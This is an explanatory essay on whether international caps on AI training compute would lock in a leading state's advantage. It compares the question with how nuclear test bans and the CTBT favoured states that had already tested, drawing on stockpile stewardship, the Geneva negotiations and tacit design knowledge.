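# Would caps on AI training compute preserve the leader's advantage, as nuclear test bans favored states with test data?

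## What does the comparison between test bans and compute caps claim?

Several proposals for slowing artificial intelligence (AI) by international agreement would limit the computing power used to train it. One worry, drawn from the history of nuclear weapons, is that such limits would preserve the leader's advantage. The United States conducted 1,030 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and it kept the measurements. China conducted 45. A ban on further testing applies equally to both countries but leaves the United States with more than twenty times as many tests to draw on. A limit on AI training might similarly let the country with the best models keep them while denying a country that was behind the usual means of matching them. The United States leads in AI, and most of this debate treats China as the trailing power. In mid-2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke,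 2026) assumed a gap of about seven months between their best models.

### Nuclear tests and the treaty of 1996

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn how a nuclear device behaves. Instruments record how much energy the device releases and how the explosion develops, and designers compare the readings with their predictions. Weapons laboratories can still use the records years later to check the computer models that help them maintain warheads they no longer test.

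Governments restricted testing in steps. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not limit the number of warheads a state may own or build, and it still allows simulation and laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

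The CTBT has never entered into force, which would require 44 named states to ratify it. The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty, lists the United States and China among those that have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), counts among several recent collapses in arms control. But Russia and the United States had already chosen to stop testing in 1991 and 1992, before the treaty existed. The comparison with AI therefore rests more on a voluntary halt by the large nuclear powers than on a binding treaty.

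### How developers train a model, and what a cap would limit

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts what comes next in fragments of an enormous body of text and other data, and a computer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Post-training then adjusts the same weights with more targeted exercises. These include examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the computer strengthens whatever led to success. Running the trained model, called inference, does not change the weights, but it also takes computing power, and a model often does better when it uses more of that power to reason before it answers.

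Training a model consists of arithmetic, so developers measure a run's size, or training compute, by counting its floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the most capable models in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

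A compute cap forbids any training run above a stated number of FLOP. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed an early version, a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold of computational resources. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict this before training it, so computing power serves as a substitute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that governments can find and control chips because, unlike algorithms and data, they are physical objects. A cap alone would be easy to evade, so proposals add other rules. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) also monitors chips in use, tracks new chips from the factory onward, and restricts research that would make the threshold less effective.

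The comparison depends just as much on what a cap would still allow. A limit on new training runs does not affect models that already exist. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep running them, an arrangement known as grandfathering. A plain cap would also permit inference and any further training under the limit. That could include distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In this respect a compute cap looks more like the 150-kiloton ceiling of 1974 than like the CTBT, because small runs remain legal.

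### The argument in four premises

Anyone who expects a cap to preserve the leader's advantage, as the end of testing is supposed to have done, needs four things to be true:

1. The leading state holds a stock of assets that it gained through the activity now forbidden.
2. The stock stays useful after the ban.
3. The activities that remain legal bring more to a state that holds the stock than to one that does not.
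4. The trailing state cannot gain an equal stock by legal means.

If all four hold, the gap between the two states persists.

In the nuclear case, the stock is test data and the warhead designs that tests have proved. In AI, it would be the weights of existing models and the data, methods and experience that went into making them. A nuclear test destroys the device and leaves a record of it, whereas a training run leaves a working model that its owner can run, sell, train further or use to train other models. The AI leader's stock is therefore closer to a combination of test records and finished weapons, which on its face makes the argument stronger for AI.

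A trained model may also lose value faster than nuclear test data. Old measurements help less with a weapon unlike any the state has tested, but the physics they describe does not change. A model loses much of its value once somebody else can make a better one cheaply.

The premise about legal activities is the easiest to overlook, but the argument depends on it. States may run simulations after a test ban, and developers may post-train and distill after a compute cap. The argument requires that simulations be better when there are many real explosions to check them against, and that post-training achieve more when it begins from a stronger model. If such work were equally productive without an existing stock of test data or strong models, the trailing state or developer could catch up without matching the leader's stock, which would then give the leader no lasting advantage.

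A nuclear state that may not set off explosions has few lawful ways to match the leader's stock of test data. A trailing state in AI has more options, because it can conduct many training runs below the cap and use models that others release. Klyman and Piliero observe in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that many models one generation behind the best are free for anyone to download.

The conclusion concerns only a qualitative lead, meaning how good the weapons or models are. A state could build more warheads or run more copies of a model without affecting that lead. The conclusion also assumes that both sides comply, and it is about the effects of an agreement, whether or not anyone intends them. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that favors halting the development of superintelligence. They list among the drawbacks of their own plan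 that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead". If they are right, at least one of the argument's premises is false for the agreement they propose.

### Who has made the comparison

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. The four premises are reconstructed from points that different people have made about nuclear weapons or about AI, but seldom about both.

The Arms Control Association explicitly argues that a nuclear test ban would preserve an American advantage. It counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Russian and 45 Chinese, and reasons that "given this advantage" the United States has a clear interest in preventing others from testing. It also says new tests would help China make warheads small enough to place several on one missile. The association presents this as a reason for Americans to ratify the test ban treaty, but a Chinese reader could see it as a reason for suspicion.

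*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the judgment that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place. Some Chinese commentators believe that Americans intend to keep China there. In September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times that such talk was a way to keep competitors from narrowing the technological divide (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). Ma was speaking of a slowdown in general and did not mention compute caps or nuclear tests.

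Scher and colleagues come closest to an outright comparison in the commentary on their draft agreement, where they cite the 150-kiloton ceiling on nuclear tests as a precedent for a numerical limit on training. They write that the ceiling somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads, and that more capable models likewise take larger training runs. They consider whether such a limit can hold back a dangerous technology, but not which state it would favor. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) draws lessons for monitoring training compute from the 1963 test-ban talks, in which Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Khrushchev offered three. He calls the analogy methodological and not strategic. Still, he writes that if a large lead in AI would prove decisive, a state that was behind might welcome early warning of its rival's training runs, while the leader would have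 no incentive to take part.

The better-known nuclear analogies for AI concern who gets the technology at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens AI training to uranium enrichment, since each depends on an input that is hard to produce and that governments might regulate. The test-ban comparison instead concerns the order among states that already have the technology. Klyman and Piliero hold that advantages in AI, unlike nuclear ones, do not plateau. If they are right, a lead preserved by a cap could be worth more to its owner than a lead in warhead design.

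Some expect the reverse. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) and the hardware to run them, and that its advantage lies in "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up". This does not quite contradict the four premises, because the institute is describing restraint that binds only one side, while the premises describe a cap that both sides keep.

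### Three meanings of "freeze"

It is natural to say that a test ban or a compute cap "freezes" something, but people use the word for three different results.

It can mean that the technology stops advancing. Scher and colleagues want this for general-purpose AI, but they doubt that a cap alone would achieve it, so their draft also prohibits research into more capable general models. A rule that stopped all progress everywhere would keep every gap the size it was when the rule began. A cap, however, stops only those who have reached it. A state whose models were weaker than the cap allowed could keep improving them until it reached the cap.

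Preserving the leader's advantage can mean keeping the gap between two states the same, however the technology changes. The test-ban comparison depends on this meaning. A state can also pursue this goal without a cap. Anthropic, the American AI company, has described a 2028 scenario in which the United States defends its advantage in computing power through tighter export controls on chips and action against Chinese distillation.

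Even then, the distance between leader and follower can be measured in capability or in the time the follower needs to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower under an agreed pause, and finds that a fixed gap in capability does not preserve a fixed catch-up time, because the supply of computing power keeps growing while both sides comply. As a hypothetical example, if the follower needed 10^25 operations to close the gap, chips that perform 10^24 operations a month would take ten months, and twice as many chips would take five. The leader would then have half as long to react if the follower cheated, even though neither side's models had changed.

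It can also mean that an agreement limits a quantity while quality keeps rising. SALT I, the Soviet-American accord of 1972, froze the number of strategic ballistic missile launchers, but a limit on the number of launchers doesn't limit how good the missiles are. Finke argues similarly that an upper limit on training compute "will not pause AI development", because better data and algorithms will keep improving the models trained under it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a developer who kept to a cap of 10^24 FLOP could, after two years, train a model that would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Both states would keep improving under the cap, and the gap between them would shrink or widen depending on which improved faster.

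## How did ending nuclear tests favor states that had already tested?

Eight states are known to have tested nuclear weapons, and some have far more test data than others. Pifer (2024), in *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, counts 2,056 tests, about half of them American.

| State | Tests | First test | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945 | 1992 |
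| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 1949 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1960 | 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1952 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1964 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1974 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | 1998 |

The figures for India and Pakistan are slightly low because analysts count some simultaneous explosions as one test. The table also leaves out any test that a state has hidden. The US government suspects that China and Russia have carried out very small explosions at their test sites. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which looks after American warheads, a team in Nevada set off chemical explosives underground that September to improve detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with a kind of test that China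 allegedly conducts in secret.

The number of tests is only a rough guide to what a state learned from them. Pifer visited the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in 1988 and saw a shaft about three feet across, and a colleague remarked that American shafts were usually eight to ten feet across. A shaft that wide has seven to eleven times the area, so it can hold many more instruments. One visitor's remark is thin evidence, but it suggests that the Americans both ran more tests and recorded more from each one.

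Other facts make the gap look smaller. Britain conducted as few tests as China, but it had used the American site in Nevada since 1962, as Johnson (2009) notes in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban talks. A state also needs records only for the kinds of warheads it keeps. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* summarizes a June 1993 meeting in Beijing between Chinese weapons scientists and American scientists and arms control specialists. One of the Americans suggested that China had tested so seldom because it had few types of warhead, and a senior Chinese scientist, speaking for himself, agreed. Forty-five tests of a few designs may serve a small arsenal about as well as several hundred serve a large and varied one.

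### From an explosion to a judgment about a warhead

A laboratory barred from exploding warheads still has to decide whether the ones in storage would work. Their materials age over the decades, and replacement parts may differ slightly from the originals. When testing was legal, a state could explode one of the altered warheads to find out whether it worked, but without tests its scientists have to infer the answer.

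Weapons scientists use a large computer program, called a code, that calculates how a device should behave based on the laws of physics and the properties of materials. They run the code on a device the state exploded years ago and compare the result with what the instruments recorded. Where the two disagree, they look for the error, correct the code and try it against other tests. Once the code reproduces many different explosions, they have some reason to trust it on untested questions, such as whether a warhead with a thirty-year-old component would still release the intended amount of energy. They then compare the predicted performance with the minimum the warhead needs to work. If the margin is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the calculation, they can judge the warhead reliable.

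States that had already tested could keep using their old test records without new explosions. John Holum, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) that data from more than 1,000 past tests would be the benchmark for analyzing American weapons in the future. Holum added that very few of those tests had been about safety or reliability. The government had mostly tested to design new weapons, but the records also turned out to be useful for maintaining existing ones.

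Scientists with a long test record can also better judge how far to trust their own predictions. R. E. Kidder, a physicist retired from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told the Chinese scientists in 1993 that he had studied the American test record and found that designers had almost always predicted the energy of an explosion well. The few exceptions were more radical designs, which the designers had already thought risky. A state with 45 tests can make the same comparison, but with far fewer cases in which a prediction could have failed, so it knows less about where its codes go wrong.

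### Stockpile stewardship

The United States organizes this work in its Stockpile Stewardship Program, which, according to Johnson, it set up in 1994 to persuade the weapons laboratories to move away from testing. The program begins with inspection. Under the plan that Holum described, technicians would remove eleven warheads of each type from the stockpile every year, dismantle and examine them, return ten, and cut up the eleventh for a fuller study. Holum told the senators that this gave a 90 percent chance of catching, within two years, a problem that affected 10 percent of the stockpile, but said he did not know how anyone had calculated the figure. If one warhead in ten is flawed, the probability that all 22 picked at random over two years are sound is 0.9^22, or about 0.1. That leaves about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one flawed warhead, and the inspectors would still have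 to recognize the flaw.

When inspection raises a question about a weapon's nuclear parts, the laboratories turn to experiments and calculation. Spaulding (2023), in *On The Future of Nuclear Testing in America*, explains that an underground test shows whether a complete device works but reveals little about how its materials behave in detail. Laboratories study the materials separately, at pressures and temperatures like those in a nuclear explosion. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore focuses powerful lasers on a tiny capsule of fuel to produce laboratory-scale fusion. At the test site in Nevada, scientists also carry out subcritical experiments, which use plutonium or substitute materials in quantities and arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Because these produce no nuclear explosion, the United States regards them as legal under the treaty. Scientists use the results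 in detailed models that run on some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

In 1998 the government expected to spend $4.5 billion a year on this work for ten years, and the Arms Control Association later put the cost at $5–7 billion a year. Richard Garwin, a physicist who also spoke at the Beijing meeting, said a state could certainly keep a reliable stockpile without testing and that the real uncertainty was how much it would cost. If a part corroded, the laboratories could build the old design again. A newer design might last thirty years instead of ten, which would save money in a large arsenal, but in a small one it was cheaper to keep rebuilding the design that had already passed its tests.

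By 2012 the program had a record to examine. An expert committee of the National Academies, in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), judged that the United States could keep its weapons safe, secure and reliable without nuclear explosions for the foreseeable future, given enough money and a national commitment. The committee listed what this would take at a minimum:

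- a strong scientific base, including supercomputers and modern laboratories for experiments without nuclear explosions
- an intensive program of inspection to discover problems in warheads
- performance margins that are large compared with the uncertainties
- modern factories for making and replacing parts
- a capable workforce

The committee lists data from past tests as part of the scientific base for certifying a weapon, along with an understanding of the physics, computation, and data from other experiments. It also complained that recent inspections had not supplied the kinds and amounts of data that future assessments would need, and that some of the factories were fifty years old. A state that kept its test records but let its factories decay and its specialists retire would lose much of the benefit, so keeping the advantage requires spending money every year. This is probably easier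 for a rich state, and here the rich state also has the most data.

### Where the old data runs out

Test data helps a state judge weapons similar to those it has exploded. The National Research Council found that the established nuclear states could probably modify their warheads without testing as long as the changes fell "within the design range of their test experience". That range is wider for a state that has exploded many different designs, and such a state also has more tested parts to combine in new warheads. Pifer gives the example of the W93, a new American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Its designers rely on designs and parts that the United States has already tested, and they do not expect to need a nuclear test before the military deploys it.

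In 1998 testimony, Holum ranked weapons by how much they depend on testing. A country could build a simple fission bomb, which gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, without testing it, as the United States did with the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. Without tests, it would very likely be impossible to develop a boosted weapon (one that uses some fusion to increase the fission energy) small enough for a missile. Two-stage thermonuclear weapons, in which a first explosion sets off a second, are more complicated still. Holum said that developing one with confidence would depend even more on test data and was beyond countries that could not test.

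Senator Thad Cochran then asked whether the advanced supercomputers that Russia and China had acquired would let them improve their weapons despite a ban. Holum thought this unlikely, and put the speed of the machines at issue at between 2 and 7 percent of what the American program was aiming for. Even with that speed and the data from 1,000 tests, the Americans expected only to confirm that their existing designs still worked, not to develop new ones. Russia and China, with slower computers and fewer tests, would be able to do less.

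This is the clearest statement in the nuclear debate of the premise that the work a ban still allows is more useful to a state that already has test data. The part about test data has held up better than the part about computers, because a country can buy or build faster computers but cannot add to its test data under a ban. Holum also underestimated what laboratories would do without testing. Spaulding writes that stewardship has exceeded expectations, and that American laboratories now feel confident enough to use it to modernize weapons and develop new designs as well as maintain old ones. The laboratories also understand the physics much better than they did when they first designed the weapons.

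If good experiments can replace some of the data from explosions, a state with few tests can catch up partly by building good laboratories. Spaulding reports that Russia, China, Britain and France have all developed programs similar to the American one. Experiments can replace test data about a single material more easily than data about a complete weapon, in which many processes happen almost at once. Similarly, the Chinese scientists who met the Americans in 1993 said that a state would still need nuclear tests to turn laboratory results from laser fusion into weapons.

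### The advantage as a selling point

Several American supporters of the test ban, including the Arms Control Association, have presented the inequality as a reason to ratify it. At the 1998 hearing, Senator Carl Levin asked how the United States would benefit if every nuclear state had to stop at its current level. Holum answered that the country had conducted hundreds more tests than anyone else and had the best computers, laboratories and instruments for evaluating its weapons. It would therefore gain, he said, by locking every country, itself included, "into place on the nuclear weapons learning curve".

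Others were still making this argument many years later. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The case for the CTBT* (2012), a supporter wrote that, given what the United States had learned from its tests, a permanent ban would provide "an enormous advantage" over other nuclear states. Pifer argued in 2024 that ratification would "lock in an American advantage", citing the number of American tests, their better instruments and the stewardship program. Some people apply the same reasoning to resumed testing, including the experts cited in Losey's *Experts* (2025), who expect that new American tests would lead other states to test and give them a chance to catch up.

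These advocates were trying to win over an American audience, so they had a strong incentive to describe the advantage as large. They did not convince the Senate, which rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. According to Pifer, opponents mainly doubted that the United States could detect cheating and that it could keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing. If old test data and new computers had not been enough to maintain the arsenal, as opponents feared, the United States would have gained much less from its test record than the treaty's supporters claimed.

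In 1993, the Chinese scientists pointed out that the United States had averaged about twenty tests a year over 48 years, while China had averaged little more than one. They argued that the countries with the most tests should therefore stop first, without making it a condition that China stop too, and that no country should use a ban to restrict others while preserving its own superiority. They also worried about the size of the arsenals, because even after the cuts then planned, Russia and the United States would each have far more weapons than China.

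### The argument over simulation in Geneva

Diplomats negotiated the treaty from January 1994 to August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. Much of the argument was about which weapons research would remain legal. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, observed that each nuclear-weapon state had a strategy for protecting its arsenal from the treaty's effects.

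The five recognized nuclear powers negotiated in private over what size of explosion was too small to count as a test. Johnson reports that the United States wanted to allow explosions equal to 1.8 kilograms of conventional explosive, and Britain about 45 kilograms. Russia wanted 10 tons and France between 100 and 300 tons. China refused to bargain over numbers and officially favored banning every weapon test that released nuclear energy, but other negotiators understood that it would want a limit of about 500 tons if any such explosions were allowed. Apart from Britain, which had access to the American test site, the states with fewer tests wanted to allow larger explosions.

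Not all American officials thought that their country's store of test data made a strict ban acceptable. In mid-1995 the Pentagon was pressing for a treaty that allowed explosions of up to 500 tons. The debate shifted toward a complete ban that August, when JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported that explosions below a kiloton would contribute little to the safety of the American stockpile. France accepted a complete ban on 10 August 1995, and President Bill Clinton did so the next day. His conditions included long-term funding for stockpile stewardship, which would substitute for explosive tests, and the right to leave the treaty and test again if officials could no longer vouch for an essential type of warhead.

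Several states without nuclear weapons objected to the substitute. In 1994 Indonesia argued that the treaty should also cover testing by supercomputer simulation, and in 1995 it formally proposed to prohibit all testing of nuclear weapons, explosive or not. It withdrew the proposal in February 1996, and Iran included similar language in its own draft later that month. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who had chaired the talks in their first year, complained in 1995 of an old pattern in disarmament, in which technologically advanced nations moved to ban a weapon or an activity for everyone else once they could do without it themselves.

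China shared some of this suspicion, although it was a nuclear power. It asked for precise definitions because it feared that the more advanced nuclear states would use loopholes to keep improving their weapons. The US Department of Energy made such fears worse in late 1995 by announcing that it would begin a series of subcritical experiments in June 1996, when diplomats hoped to finish the treaty. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticized the plan when the talks resumed. Holum tried to reassure the delegates that a ban would still prevent the nuclear powers from developing more advanced weapons.

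India made the complaint most persistently. It had tested only once, in 1974, so it had almost no data of its own to check simulations against. In a statement reported by the India Environment Portal, its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, said the treaty should leave "no loophole" for refining nuclear weapons, with or without explosions. Another Indian diplomat made the same demand in New York, according to a United Nations (1996) summary from that August. The defense analyst Jasjit Singh argued in Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* that because the treaty did not ban tests without explosions, it would set the terms for a new arms race in the quality of weapons.

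Other delegates suspected that India was looking for reasons to stay out of the treaty. Johnson describes how India neglected to work with potential supporters, and how reports appeared at the end of 1995 that it was preparing a test. But India's complaint could be correct whatever its motives were. Laboratory work did remain legal, and the states with the most test data were best placed to benefit from it.

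### The last French and Chinese tests

France and China both carried out a final series of tests during the talks. France had suspended testing in 1992. It told the conference in 1994 that it could accept a ban only if it could maintain its deterrent by technical means, including "the acquisition of simulation capabilities". Its simulations were not yet good enough, and Johnson took the statement as an early sign that France would test again unless the treaty allowed it to obtain the data another way. Until April 1995, France and Britain asked for permission to test in exceptional circumstances, arguing that Russia and the United States had more kinds of warheads and could retire one that became unreliable.

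Two months later the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests. France carried out six, the last in January 1996, to prepare its laboratories to maintain the arsenal without explosions. It had conducted 204 tests before these six, more than four times China's eventual total, but still wanted more. This suggests that the right measurements can matter more than the number of tests. France faced a considerable political backlash. Australia froze some defense cooperation, and consumers in several countries boycotted French wine.

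Singh linked these tests to the freedom to simulate afterwards, arguing that France had tested and China was still testing because both expected weapons to keep improving in laboratories once explosions had ended. Singh also noted that the United States had agreed to give France technological help, so France expected to benefit from American experience as well as from its own last tests. Together with Britain's use of the Nevada site, this weakens the premise that a state with less data has no lawful way to get more, because an ally of the leader could obtain some of what it lacked by agreement. China, which was not an ally, had to rely on its own tests.

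China had conducted 38 tests by the Beijing meeting in June 1993 and carried out seven more, nearly a sixth of its total, between then and July 1996. Its scientists told the American visitors that they were working on insensitive high explosives, conventional explosives that are less likely to go off in an accident. They needed a few more tests for this and were not sure they could finish by 1996, but they said they did not want to keep testing indefinitely. They also asked how anyone could be confident for thirty to fifty years in weapons that nobody was allowed to test. In Geneva, Chinese diplomats said they would conclude a treaty no later than 1996 and made it clear that they would not conclude one before that year.

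The timing of China's last tests angered other governments. China exploded a device on 15 May 1995, a few days after the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed that the nuclear powers should show the "utmost restraint" until the test ban came into force. In June 1996, according to the records of the Conference on Disarmament, Canada deplored another Chinese test and urged China to cancel the one it still planned. China carried out that test on 29 July and began its moratorium the next day, eight weeks before the test ban treaty opened for signature.

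For most of the talks, China also sought an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers might use for excavation or mining. Opponents replied that such a device is essentially the same as a bomb, so research on one could serve as research on the other. An exception would have given a state with few tests a lawful way to collect more data. In June 1996 China accepted a compromise under which treaty members could permit such explosions only by agreeing unanimously at two separate conferences, which made approval very unlikely.

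China signed on these terms despite the gap in test data. Zou Yunhua's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998) gives several reasons. The government thought the text was balanced on the whole and the best the negotiations could produce. It wanted peace so that it could concentrate on economic growth, and it already had a nuclear force that it considered effective for self-defense. Zou's account is close to the official Chinese position and may leave out less flattering motives, but it fits what the weapons scientists had said in private in 1993, that China had never planned to match the United States and Russia. A state that wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack could accept a permanent disadvantage in test data, as long as its existing warheads kept working.

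## Has the end of testing kept the nuclear leaders ahead?

If the end of testing preserved the leaders' advantage, states with few tests should still find advanced warheads hard to develop thirty years later, and American and Russian warheads should still work. There is fair evidence for both, but it shows a much clearer advantage for the five recognized nuclear powers over newer ones than for the United States over China.

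### What a state can learn without large tests

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences estimated what states could achieve with nuclear explosions of different sizes, depending on how much they had tested before. The table abridges these estimates as reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. In the table, a safety test checks that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off its conventional explosives at one point.

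| Size of explosion | Could a state hide it? | State with less test experience | State with more test experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (subcritical experiments) | Legal | Simple, bulky fission weapons | The same, plus limited insight into boosted weapons |
| Under 0.1 ton | Probably | Safety tests, with difficulty | Safety tests; checks on small fission designs (about 10 tons) |
| 0.1 to 10 tons | Probably | Safety tests | Safety tests; checks on fission designs of about 100 tons |
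| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | Sometimes | Slightly better fission weapons | Partial development of the first stage of thermonuclear weapons |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Unlikely | Boosted weapons; eventually some thermonuclear ones | Boosted and some thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 20 kilotons | No | Eventually, full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New configurations of both |

In almost every row, the more experienced state gets more out of the same explosion, and also more out of work that involves no explosion. This supports the premise that the work a ban still allows favors states that already have test data. According to the Arms Control Association, the tests a newcomer would probably need for a thermonuclear missile warhead are so large that monitors would very likely detect them.

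The ban limits the leaders too. The National Research Council judged that they would probably need several more large tests to deploy a new type of strategic weapon outside the range of designs they have tested. Erath (2023), in *No Good Reason for Nuclear Testing, Part 2*, writes that the United States planned its whole weapons program, including the current modernization, so that it would not need explosive tests.

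The Academy does not name countries in its table, but the Arms Control Association lists China among the states with a substantial history of testing, along with the United States, Russia, France and Britain. That would put China, with 45 tests, in the same column as the United States, with 1,030. Sorting eight countries into two columns is crude, and countries in the same column may differ greatly. Still, the estimates suggest that the first few dozen tests matter far more than the next few hundred.

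China's early history fits this. It exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964 and its first thermonuclear device in 1967, a step that took the United States seven years and Britain five. Latecomers avoid some dead ends because they know from the start that the weapon is possible. They are not always faster, though, since France took eight years.

### Arsenals since 1996

China has not declared a test since July 1996, but it has built many more warheads. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that calls the Chinese arsenal "rapidly expanding". The test ban does not prevent this, because a state can keep producing designs it has already proved in tests. China has also modernized the missiles that carry its warheads, which requires flight tests but not nuclear tests.

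This growth is consistent with the claim that the ban preserved a qualitative lead, but it makes that lead look less valuable. The American government has been holding talks with China about the size of China's arsenal, and better American warheads do little to address that. If China had also fielded advanced warheads unlike any it tested before 1996, that would be evidence against the claim, but the designs are secret and outsiders can only guess.

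India, Pakistan and North Korea refused to sign the treaty, and all three tested after it opened for signature. India announced five explosions on two days in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Both then declared they would stop testing, and Pakistan added that it would not be the first in the region to resume. North Korea is the only state known to have tested in this century.

These tests are exceptions to the premise that a trailing state cannot add to its stock of data, since a state can still test if it stays outside the agreement and accepts the political and economic consequences. But few such tests have taken place. By the usual count, the three countries have carried out ten since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests worldwide in the previous half-century. No signatory has openly broken the ban.

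### Knowledge that designers cannot write down

The treaty's American opponents feared that it would erode the leader's own arsenal, and stockpile stewardship was only a few years old when the Senate voted in 1999. There is also a more general reason to doubt that test records alone are enough. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words. In a newspaper version, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. If designers stop working and train no successors, this knowledge is lost, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of it even with all the documents.

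Their evidence comes partly from interviews with several dozen current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which includes a version of the article, quotes one who said that the computer codes explained at best 95 percent of the physical phenomena in an explosion, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 percent of it. A successful test did not prove a code right, because several models might account for the same measurements, and a model that worked for one weapon could fail badly for another.

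Designers filled the gap by judging which parts of a code to trust and which flaws in a warhead mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system about parts with small nicks or scratches. One designer tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the country.

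MacKenzie and Spinardi also studied how the ability to build bombs spread. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project and a Soviet spy, gave Moscow a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, although much of that effort went into producing plutonium. The Livermore laboratory had access to documents from the older laboratory at Los Alamos, but its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, partly because it had deliberately tried something different.

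The strongest evidence about a test ban comes from an earlier pause, when the United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Staff who remembered the period said that people relied more on their calculations, especially once some senior colleagues had left. After testing resumed, an explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how much the decay of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in boosted weapons, affected performance. This cast doubt on many warheads that designers had trusted.

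If this is right, the leader keeps its test records but gradually loses its designers' judgment. Someone who began at Los Alamos at 25 and finished ten years' training when the United States stopped testing in 1992 would be 69 in 2026. China's last test was only four years later, so its designers have had nearly as long to forget. But the United States may have had more to lose. Its designers had pushed some weapons "near the cliff", where small changes in conditions could make them fail, while heavier and simpler designs tolerate such changes better. Everyone MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed agreed that weapons near the cliff required experienced judgment.

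MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several objections themselves. Some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a test ban, and it came from people whose jobs depended on weapons design. The first tests of foreign programs all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the theory that the necessary skills are hard to recreate. They mainly asked whether the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons after disarmament, so they did not try to work out how a ban would change the order among nuclear powers.

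### Whether stewardship can replace experience

Supporters of stewardship reply that it preserves some of this judgment and makes some of it unnecessary. Younger scientists can study old test records and take part in subcritical experiments while older colleagues are still there to explain them. Better measurements and faster computers can also allow codes to calculate what designers once judged by instinct. According to the Arms Control Association, the government held in 2025 that the deployed warheads had remained safe, secure and effective since 1992 without explosive tests.

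This assessment comes from the organizations that do the work, and they would probably offer reassurance whether or not it was correct. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted that confidence in computer models would grow after a ban, helped by detailed on-screen simulations. Confidence also grew after 1958, and that time it was misplaced. The laboratories believe they now understand the effects that surprised them then, but they cannot check their current beliefs with a nuclear explosion.

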